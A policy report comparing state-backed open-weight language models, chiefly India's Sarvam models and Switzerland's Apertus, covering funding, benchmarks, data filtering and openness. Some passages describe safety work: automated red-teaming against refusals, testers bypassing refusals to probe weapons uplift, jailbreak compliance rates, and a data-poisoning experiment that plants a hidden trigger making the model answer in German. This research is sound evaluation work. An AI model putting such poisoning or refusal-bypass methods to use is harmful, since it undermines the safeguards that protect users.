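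According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models from scratch in India on the Mission's chips. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The smaller uses 2.4 billion of its 32 billion and was trained on 16 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, the two pre-training runs took about 7 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 operations. Their total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 4% of what 4,096 H100s could do in six months at 40% of their rated speed. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning presumably took up much of the remaining capacity.

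The models cover all 22 of India's officially recognized languages, though Sarvam concentrated its multilingual training data on the ten most widely spoken. Sarvam also built its own tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English breaks an Odia or Santali word into many small pieces, and the model produces each piece separately, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Sarvam's tokenizer uses fewer pieces. For the 30B model, Sarvam says this and other optimizations raise speed in Indian languages up to tenfold for the same quality of service.

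To test its models in all 22 languages, Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into each language, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use for texting. Google's Gemini 3 then compared the models' answers in pairs. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and the 30B model won 89%. However, Sarvam designed the test, and prompts first written in English are unlikely to include many questions that only an Indian would ask. Gemini may also be a poor judge of the smaller languages.

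### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2, 2026) gave the larger model 18 points on the company's Intelligence Index and the smaller one 12, compared with 8 for the earlier Sarvam-M. Both models scored well below China's GLM-4.7-Flash, which scored 30. Mistral Large 4's score of 26 comes from a later, harder version of the index, so it isn't directly comparable.

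| Test | Run by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (China) | GPT-OSS-120B (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition math) | Sarvam | 85.8 | 69.2 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

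*Scores as published in March and April 2026.*

Sarvam 105B is good at math and tool use but poor at practical programming. Artificial Analysis scored it at 1.5% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of coding agents, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. IFM's K2 Horizon 7B, released six months later, did far better than Sarvam 105B on SWE-bench Verified.

Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model available by April, scored 27 on the index. Sarvam could therefore have produced a better general model at much lower cost by adapting Mistral's weights again. Starting from scratch gave it control over the data and a team that knows how to train a model of this size.

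Sarvam released an upgraded model, Sarvam-105B-1711, on November 22, 2026. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as open-weight and reports that it matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on Sarvam's own tests, at less than a fifth of the price. Flash-Lite models are among Google's cheapest, so Sarvam is now competing on price and languages more than on ability.

### BharatGen and Soket

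The Mission's largest grant went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The grant is 9.88 billion rupees ($112 million), four times what Sarvam received, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* says it is for multilingual open-source models. By February 2026, BharatGen had launched Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 languages, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. PIB says the consortium's plans extend to trillions of parameters, so most of the grant presumably pays for future work.

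Soket AI, a Bengaluru startup, has also delivered a smaller model than it first proposed. When the Mission selected it in 2025, Soket planned an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for uses including defense, healthcare and education. EKA-1, the first model in its Project EKA, has 26 billion parameters. Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reported the launch of the open-weight version on December 3.

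The Mission led Soket's $27 million funding round, according to Telecompaper's *India's Soket AI raises USD 27 million to develop AI foundation models*. A lead investor can usually negotiate conditions that a 1–2% shareholder cannot, so the government was in a better position to ask for a say over Soket's future releases than over Sarvam's.

### The Indian case for open models

Language is the most distinctive part of the argument. A foreign company has little commercial reason to make its model good at Manipuri. With open weights, a university or state government can do the extra training itself without paying for a model. Gupta and colleagues add that proprietary models may not suit India's needs in areas such as health and farming.

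Sarvam optimized its 30B model to run on a laptop, so it could be useful to clinics and schools that cannot pay for each request or that lack reliable internet.

Indian officials also think of models as digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems that the state provides and anyone can build on. Aadhaar, the national identity system, is the best-known example. In his foreword to the brief by Gupta and colleagues, Singh describes computing, datasets and models this way. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the state runs Aadhaar and can fix it for everyone at once, but nobody can fix every copy of a model's weights once they are published.

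Some of the public uses do not need open release. Aadhaar's operator, for example, is installing a Sarvam system on its own secure servers to offer voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages, and a contract can provide the private copy it needs. The case for open release depends on the benefit to other users, especially small organizations that would never negotiate a contract with Sarvam.

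### Scale and actual use

Critics have good reason to doubt that India is spending enough per project. The 237 projects the government counted in July 2026 had approval for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, an average of four or five chips for a year each. That count cannot include Sarvam's full allocation, which alone is nearly 18 million GPU-hours. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam now plans a model with more than a trillion parameters. Training it well would take far more computing than the company used for its published models.

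The Mission's repository, AIKosh, also shows little sign of heavy demand. According to a PIB paper, it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025. It held about 6,000 datasets and models, so the average item had been downloaded four or five times. Developers may prefer Hugging Face. Sarvam's hosted products have more users, and PIB reports more than 100 million interactions with its conversational service, but customers could use those products even if the weights were closed.

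In November 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (*Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, Business Standard, 2026). Two days later, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) discussed the company's decision to offer Chinese models as well, though Bordoloi thinks India's position is better than most people say. The decision does not necessarily contradict the warning, because nobody abroad can cut off a Chinese open model running on Indian servers. But if Sarvam's customers want Chinese models, the Mission's models are not yet good enough to replace them.

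### Safety checks

In its call for proposals, the Mission asked applicants to reduce bias, protect personal data and comply with Indian law, but not to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary.

For safety training, Sarvam wrote a set of rules for its models' behavior and built a dataset of risky requests, including some specific to India. It then used automated red-teaming to find prompts that got past the models' refusals, and trained the models on safe answers to those prompts. Its release post gives dozens of scores for math, coding and languages but none for safety. Outsiders cannot tell from the post how often the models refuse harmful requests, or what the models can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

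In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute that would work through universities and other partners. The first eight projects under the Mission's safety program mostly concern bias, privacy, explainability and auditing. One at IIT Jodhpur is more relevant to open weights because it aims to make open-source models "unlearn" chosen material while keeping their other abilities. If this worked reliably, developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. However, researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned material with a little further training.

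The models that Sarvam released in March are unlikely to add to severe risks, because they are much worse at programming than other free models. Their errors are a more immediate problem. Artificial Analysis found that both models tend to guess when they should decline to answer. They scored −60 and −72 on its AA-Omniscience index, which penalizes wrong answers. This is a serious flaw in models meant for public services, where a person asking about a pension or a crop disease may have no way to check the answer. The models' fluency in 22 languages could also help scammers reach people whose languages foreign models handle badly, and the Apache 2.0 license doesn't prohibit this. Gupta and colleagues suggest licenses that restrict harmful uses, but scammers would ignore the restrictions.

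## Switzerland: Apertus, a fully open public model

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights, the code and instructions for rebuilding the training data, which excludes text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Apertus trails commercial open-weight models by a wide margin, partly because of these data restrictions. The team also bypassed the model's refusals to test whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Mistral and IFM published no such test for their flagship models.

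### Builders, money and motives

ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) under a joint program, the Swiss AI Initiative. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), also lists contributors from five other Swiss universities and advisers from the law firm Vischer.

Public funding came mostly as computing time and, presumably, university salaries. CSCS granted the project time on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Training the larger model used up to 4,096 chips at once and took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and other overhead. At the price India pays for H100s, which belong to the same generation, those hours would have cost just under $10 million. The run took 6.7 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic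 risk.

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. The abstract of Schlag's May 2026 talk, published by SUPSI (2026), a university in southern Switzerland, presents Apertus as a public response to the concentration of AI development in private companies. Jaggi said at the launch that the team wanted to provide a "blueprint" for a trustworthy and sovereign model, according to Swisscom (2025), the telecom company and strategic partner in the initiative. Others can use a blueprint only if they can read it, so the team had a reason to publish everything that is missing from the Mistral and Sarvam releases.

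### What the team published

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team released each as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions, under the Apache 2.0 license. It also released the training code, the evaluation code, the fine-tuning data and checkpoints from throughout training, along with scripts that rebuild the 15-trillion-token pre-training corpus from public datasets. This makes Apertus fully open, like K2 Horizon, whereas Mistral discloses almost nothing about its data.

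The team used this openness to set up an experiment on sabotage. Someone who plants documents on the web might insert a hidden behavior into any model that later trains on them. To study this harmlessly, the team planted 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, along with conversations meant to teach the model to answer in German whenever a certain string of characters appears. Because the planted documents and the checkpoints are public, outsiders can look for when the model picks up such a behavior during training and check whether later training removes it.

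### Honoring opt-outs after the fact

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may take. Many owners blocked AI crawlers only recently, after their pages were already in public datasets. Developers who respect robots.txt at all usually apply the rules that were in force when the page was collected, so these later objections have no effect.

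The Apertus team applied websites' January 2025 crawling rules to web data collected between 2013 and 2024. It ranked sites by how much text they contributed to two large public datasets, took the top million English and top million non-English sites, and checked their robots.txt files for blocks on AI crawlers. If a site had one, the team removed the blocked content from every year of the data. This eliminated about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. In the multilingual data, three-quarters of the removed documents came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler.

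The method has gaps. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission and did not check sites outside the top two million. A newspaper's article can also remain in the training data if someone copied it to a forum that doesn't block crawlers.

Removing web pages whose owners opted out seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a separate paper, Fan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Apertus, found that models lost almost no general knowledge when opt-outs were honored, but did worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing.

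Restricting the fine-tuning data hurt performance more. The team kept only datasets whose licenses allow redistribution and commercial use. In a trial with a partly trained 8B model, this lowered the average score by about 6% on 13 benchmarks and by about 4% on multilingual ones. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, where the score fell from 54% to 39%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept this loss as necessary for responsible development.

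### Filtering personal data and toxic text

To protect privacy, the team used pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers in the text, and replaced each match with a neutral marker. It exempted math and code, where this method produces many false positives.

Pattern-based filtering of personal data is the weakest of the compliance methods. The patterns do not catch names, home addresses or medical details, and the team calls the filtering a best effort without estimating how much it missed. In manual tests, the finished model consistently declined to give information about private individuals, though less reliably when a name resembled a famous person's. These tests reveal little about what personal data the model learned.

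The team also trained classifiers to recognize toxic text in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This filter did not cover the rest of the corpus's 1,811 languages, although the nine include several of the largest.

### Training the model not to recite

A model that has seen a passage many times may reproduce it word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Apertus used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50:

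L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The skipped tokens remain in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them at that point in the text. If it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

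The gaps have to fall in the same places in every identical copy of a text, or the model could fill them in from another copy. The training program therefore calculates their positions from the preceding 50 tokens, which are the same in each copy.

To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the model the start of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the real continuation. The overlap score was about 0.18 out of 1, no higher than for comparable books it had not planted. The score barely rose after 128 repetitions.

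The method failed for famous texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 had an overlap of 0.7 or more, and all came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These texts appear across the web with different line breaks and spacing. A single extra token changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model is eventually trained on every word. The same could happen with a popular song or a widely copied news article, which are more likely than an obscure book to lead to a lawsuit.

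The Goldfish loss did not noticeably reduce performance when the team trained pairs of smaller models with and without it. The 8B version with the Goldfish loss was slightly better on most tests. This protection also stays in place when someone downloads the weights, unlike a filter on a chatbot's output.

The team designed its data methods to comply with the EU AI Act. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative still described Apertus on its website as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By the autumn it had replaced this with the slogan "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the law in the site's summary. The more cautious wording is sensible, given the gaps in the filters.

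### What the safety tests covered

Because users can train away an open model's refusals, Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that safety has to come mainly from what the model never learned, and that whoever runs the model as a service should block jailbreaks. They therefore ruled jailbreak resistance out of scope.

They still reported that the 70B model complied in 32% of cases on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. It complied with 10% of plain requests and 36% of those that used simple human-written jailbreaks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B complied in 39% of all cases and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 11%. Apertus was also somewhat worse than the leading open-weight models on a test of social bias. Ibrahim (2025) likewise reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in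 commercial systems.

To test safety in languages other than English, the team used LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Serbian. Results varied little between languages, and English was not reliably the safest. This is encouraging, because translating a harmful request into a less common language often gets past a model's refusals. But LinguaSafe covers none of Switzerland's national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh), and the other safety benchmarks were in English.

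The most informative tests were manual. Testers bypassed the model's refusals and asked for help making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons from household materials. The model gave fragments of instructions with worrying ingredients, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than easily available sources. They then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. The model gave generic safety warnings and never identified the procedures as ones that could produce weapons.

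Other manual tests covered military tactics, medical misinformation and disinformation in less common languages. The model usually refused to confirm false medical claims, but it did worse in languages with little training data, whose speakers may have few other sources to check. The team found no problems it considered serious enough to delay the release.

That judgment was probably right for this model, but the test had limits. The team reported impressions, not scores, and asked about household weapons but not about the laboratory work needed to grow a pathogen. They also did not measure how well the model could carry out a cyberattack. The model may lack dangerous knowledge mostly because it is weak in general, since none of the data filters targeted chemistry or biology. A more capable successor trained on similar data could have more of that knowledge, so a good result for Apertus 1.0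 is weak evidence about later versions.

### A Swiss charter and a Chinese judge

The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter to guide the model on political and moral questions. Its 11 articles are based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages. One article requires the model to leave control with humans and not to seek power or try to preserve itself.

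The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter and kept the answers of the 88% who passed an attention check. Among those with an opinion, agreement averaged 97%. This is not surprising, because few people object to a chatbot that is accurate, respectful and careful. Disagreements would appear when two articles conflict. A second task asked people to rank the articles by importance, but it only partly addressed such conflicts. The team plans to open the charter to wider public revision.

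To apply the charter, the team collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects, along with answers from Llama and Qwen models and from Apertus itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B received the full charter and graded each answer from 1 to 9, so a Chinese model judged how well the answers followed Swiss values. The team then ranked each answer by the share of ten Apertus answers whose grades it matched or beat, and trained Apertus to favor high-ranking answers. Outsiders can repeat the grading with another judge because the charter and the grading instructions are public. But a bias in how Qwen applied the charter could have passed into Apertus, and the survey of residents would not have detected it.

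### New versions and actual uses

The team introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, on June 15, 2026. The models demonstrate two ways of shrinking a large model: distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They can run on modest hardware.

Apertus 1.5 followed on July 24, again in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to CSCS (2026), it accepts images and audio as well as text, and is better than the first version at reasoning and using software tools. Apertus 2.0 is on the roadmap for 2027.

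The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the canton's own computing center installed the tool as a closed system. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs Apertus in its newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

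By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. His figures are more meaningful, since downloads do not show whether anyone used the model. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the team arranged that month to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. This feedback gives the developers some of the information about everyday use that they lose by publishing weights.

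### Whether a weaker model is good enough

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable". The team's own tests show a large gap.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (15 languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
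| HumanEval (short programs, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss regional knowledge) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

*Scores in percent for the instruction-trained versions, from the 2025 technical report. Apertus and OLMo 2 are fully open, and the other two are open-weight.*

Llama and Qwen answered questions more accurately than Apertus, even about Switzerland. This may be because the Apertus team collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions, parliamentary records and other local texts but left them out of pre-training to keep the model neutral. However, Apertus was better than Llama at translating between German and Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, after training on nearly 47,000 Romansh examples.

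Openness and compliance explain only part of Apertus's performance gap. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters, but it did better than Apertus on general knowledge and math. The Apertus team had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which usually improves math and coding, so later versions could improve without abandoning the data rules.

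Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with other models but not closed it. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a search tool for residents' questions and found its answers more useful than before. But it still kept to the facts in its sources less reliably than commercial models did, and Liip had not used Apertus for any client. Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that require several independent steps.

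Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", but about giving organizations something trustworthy to build on. That argument is convincing for research. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for its SEA-LION project, said his organization chose the model because researchers need to know exactly what data went into it. EPFL's MeditronFO, an open framework for building medical models, uses Apertus for the same reason. Other developers can also reuse the team's methods, which let a 3B test model match a standard design while using 30–40% less training data.

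The case for full openness is weaker for ordinary government use. Ticino could have kept its documents just as private by running Llama or Qwen on the same servers. Full openness matters to a canton mainly if it wants evidence that the developers respected copyright and opt-outs, or if an auditor needs to trace an error to the training data. A canton that chooses Apertus for these reasons gives up little in translation, where the model is already good, but would have to accept a clearly worse tool for coding or complex office work.

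Apertus also uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about the allocation. The project costs little compared with South Korea's frontier program, but other Swiss researchers want the same chips, and a larger successor would need more of them.

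## Why these programs favor open weights, and what works against it

Developers in all five countries have published model weights, and so have most state-backed developers elsewhere. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter article by a co-author of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) index, covers 50 language model projects that governments outside the United States and China were backing in January 2026. Thirty-seven had released weights, and six more had promised to. Eleven of the 37 imposed restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Three projects were clearly closed.

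Advocates give five arguments linking sovereignty to openness. Most of these explain why a government would want to hold a model's weights, but not why it would release them to everyone else.

### Five reasons for openness, tested on the five cases

**Secure access.** If a model's weights sit on a country's own servers, nobody can cut off access the way Washington cut off Mythos 5 in June 2026. Developers in the United Arab Emirates had this protection when they built the first K2 Think on Alibaba's published weights. But that was another country's model, and a government can secure access to a domestic one without publication. India's perpetual license, for example, lets it use the models it subsidized whether or not the developers publish them. Publication mainly protects foreign users, such as a Danish ministry that downloads Mistral Large 4 and no longer depends on France.

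South Korea is the best example of how open weights allow inspection, because outsiders could trace Naver's vision encoder to Alibaba from the published weights. Weights alone can be misleading, though, and Upstage needed its training records to clear itself. The Swiss team routinely publishes that kind of evidence. France is the weakest example because Mistral is secretive about its data.

**Public money.** Many people think taxpayers should get a public good for their money, something anyone can use without leaving less for others. Switzerland's program fits this argument well. In India, the same argument helped push Sarvam to promise open models. But public funding and open weights don't always go together. Mistral publishes weights although most of its money is private, and South Korea's frontier program, by far the largest subsidy in the five countries, may produce a closed model.

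Weights are also only partly a public good. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do nothing until somebody pays for chips and engineers to run them. The paper argues that governments should fund running and improving open models as well as training them. The Swiss canton of Ticino can use Apertus because it has its own computing center, which a village school lacks.

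A latecomer that cannot win on quality can attract users and contributors by giving its model away. Mistral did this in 2023, when it had no customers, and Apertus has gained more than 100 adapted versions. India is a weaker example because Sarvam's business seems to depend more on its hosted services.

Users gained by releasing open weights are easy to lose, because a developer that downloads free weights signs no contract and can start from a competitor's model next time. Consensus Drift counts six national projects that built on Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, but none that a government announced between March and December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen gained one national project in every quarter of that year.

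**Self-hosting.** Governments also buy systems they can run themselves. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) suggests that they may use commercial models for routine tasks and seek more control over sensitive ones. Mistral has made a business of providing that control. It writes in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models in their own data centers and cloud environments. *$100B sovereign AI boom*, from the investor research firm Sacra, puts Mistral's annualized revenue at $400 million in January 2026, 20 times the figure a year earlier.

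Self-hosting an open model can be cheap. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes et al., 2026) describes a chatbot for Portugal's roughly 2,300 online public services, built on a small open model. The chatbot runs on one machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. The paper reports that it performs similarly to the government's existing chatbot, which a large technology company supplies. But public demand doesn't always lead developers to release weights. South Korea's free national chatbots can use Korean models through an API, which allows the weights to stay closed.

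### Holding weights without publishing them

A government can meet nearly all of these needs without releasing the weights, because sovereignty in this sense only requires having them. It can commission a model, keep the weights in its own data center, let its auditors examine them, and give hospitals and ministries access. Oman takes roughly this approach with its Moein model, which Consensus Drift lists as closed and meant for internal government use.

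Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, ranks sovereign models on government-led ownership, building from scratch, depth in local languages and wide use, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. It does not score openness. Falcon-H1, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, came first, and keeping its weights private would not obviously have lowered its score.

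Private institutions can follow the same route. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, retrained an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The company used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and about three dozen technical staff. The final training run cost less than $450,000, though the whole project cost about $40 million. On the company's tests, the model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, but its coding got somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues recommend the method to other institutions that want private models.

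A ministry could do the same without having to publish the result, but only if somebody else had published the starting weights. Countries can therefore benefit from open models without supplying any, so each has a reason to let others bear the cost.

Building national models on other developers' open weights works only while those developers keep publishing. Meta's Llama was the most common base for national models, but Meta said its newer Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form. An internal review had found that, before safeguards were applied, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's high-risk threshold. Alibaba has also signaled that it may publish less. Consensus Drift suggests that countries that train models from scratch could add to the supply by releasing them. This is the best sovereignty argument for publication, though no agreement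 requires countries that benefit to publish anything in return.

### What fills the gap in each country

| Country | How the state could have the models without publication | Likeliest reason for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| France | Buy private copies from Mistral | Free weights bring customers for Mistral's paid services |
| United Arab Emirates | Keep the weights inside its own institutes | International standing and foreign researchers' attention |
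| South Korea | Demand copies in return for chips | The teams promised it, and evaluators reward use by other companies |
| India | Use its perpetual license | Public pressure, and reaching users who cannot pay for a service |
| Switzerland | Keep the weights at its public universities | Academic habit, and a wish for others to copy the method |

*The reasons are inferences from what developers and officials have said and done.*

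The Emirati motive is soft power, which governments rarely put first. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists it as one of three main motives for sovereign AI, alongside national interest and technological sovereignty. A secret model brings little soft power, so publishing makes more sense for this motive than for the other two.

Some of these reasons will probably last longer than others. Mistral's will last as long as free weights help sell its services, and the Korean contest will lose influence over its teams once it stops lending them chips. The Swiss reason is probably the most durable, because publishing research is a large part of a public university's work. The Emirati government could stop releasing weights as soon as it valued a secret advantage more than good publicity.

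### Revenue, secrecy, rivals and cost

A developer that gives away its weights has to sell something else. Mistral sells hosting, custom models and long-term computing capacity, and plans to build up to one gigawatt of that capacity by 2030. In August 2026 it announced that it would also host GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from Z.ai. Other cloud companies can likewise sell access to Mistral's open models, unless the license restricts this, as Large 4's does. If such restrictions fail to protect its revenue, Mistral has a reason to close its best models again.

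Defense work favors secrecy much more strongly. Mistral (2026) says it is doing joint research with AMIAD, the French defense ministry's AI agency, on robotics, automation and embedded systems. A military has good reason to keep an opponent from studying the model inside its equipment. Grogan expects a classified national security branch of AI to split permanently from the commercial one, with different data and rules. South Korea's plans for its cybersecurity model already suggest such a split.

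Mistral's Large 4 is the main counterexample. *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reported in May that Mistral was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks. By the end of October, anyone could download Large 4. Keeping the weights secret would have had limited value while similar Chinese models were free.

For the same reason, concern about arming rivals has had little visible effect so far. A developer near the frontier faces a different choice, as Meta found with Muse Spark. If South Korea's frontier program produced a model better than any free one, publishing it would give North Korean hackers a tool they could not get elsewhere.

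Rising training costs add to the pressure for revenue. Apertus cost little enough that a public research system could treat it as an experiment. South Korea's frontier program will cost billions, and its private partners will want a return.

Countries can also share the cost of building a model. Tan and colleagues observe that Europe's separate national language models split public computing power so finely that no project had enough for a frontier model. Joint projects are likely to favor openness because every participating country wants a copy of the model and none wants another country to control it, a reason that doesn't apply to a single large investor-backed company.

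### Aleph Alpha's retreat

Aleph Alpha, a startup from Heidelberg, had political goodwill and government customers but could not keep up with the cost of building models. In 2023 many Germans saw it as the country's answer to OpenAI, and that November it announced more than $500 million in funding. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its venture funding at only about $126 million. Research money and promised orders probably account for most of the difference. A month after the announcement, Mistral raised €385 million, and it reached a valuation of $6 billion the following June (Fortune, 2024).

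Unlike Mistral, Aleph Alpha did not become known for open weights. The European Open Source AI Index considered adding Aleph Alpha's Luminous model and found plenty of documentation, but could not locate the model itself.

In September 2024, Aleph Alpha moved away from large language models to PhariaAI, a software platform for businesses and public authorities that can also run other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model", according to The Decoder. heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis later left and that the Schwarz Group, the retailer behind the Lidl supermarkets, gained influence.

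On September 16, 2026, Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz planned to provide €500 million, and a consortium backed by the Canadian government was considering another $3 billion. Germany's former champion may therefore become part of a company that Canada also regards as its own.

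Releasing open weights might have won Aleph Alpha more users, but it would not have funded the company's training runs. Mistral raised more money and sold closed models during the same period, so its survival is not good evidence that openness was decisive. Aleph Alpha's retreat shows that customers would not pay enough for a model just because it was European. It also supports one practical reason for publishing weights: customers can keep using them if the champion changes course or gets new owners. A contract that gives each customer a copy would protect them nearly as well.

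### Other national programs

Germany has since backed a public research effort, SOOFI, in which German research institutes and companies are training a model from scratch for open release. In OpenEuroLLM, which the European Union helps fund, universities, companies and supercomputing centers are building open models for Europe's languages. Spain's ALIA, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, also trains from scratch and covers regional languages such as Catalan and Basque. These projects are closer to Apertus than to Mistral, because research institutions do much of the work and can publish the weights without first finding a way to make money from them.

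Japan's GENIAC program works more like the IndiaAI Mission. Through it, the economy ministry subsidizes computing for many developers instead of picking a single champion. Qatar's Fanar is a state-backed Arabic project whose third version was due in December 2026. Its developers trained one of the first Fanar models from scratch and adapted another from Google's open Gemma.

Adaptation is the more common approach worldwide. Counterpoint, a market research firm, assessed 170 active models in more than 80 countries for the first half of 2026, and Middle East AI News reports that 56% were adaptations of existing open models. The count depends on what Counterpoint accepts as a sovereign model. South Korea had the largest share of models built from scratch, at 17%, followed by Japan at 11%.

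CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) indexed 184 projects of all kinds in 67 countries by mid-2026. About 40% of the model projects involved training from scratch, the highest share so far, and CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all of them are far behind the frontier. Three-fifths of the adapted models with a known foreign base started from an American one.

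### Sovereignty as a product

Skeptics regard "sovereign" as a sales label. Yew and colleagues argue that technology companies have turned a disputed political idea into something they can sell, which lets them define it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says every country needs sovereign AI, and his company sells the chips, the software and much of the related training. Cohere and Aleph Alpha, two companies from different countries, advertise their merger as a "transatlantic sovereign AI solution" in Cohere (2026), a phrase that leaves it unclear which state would be in control.

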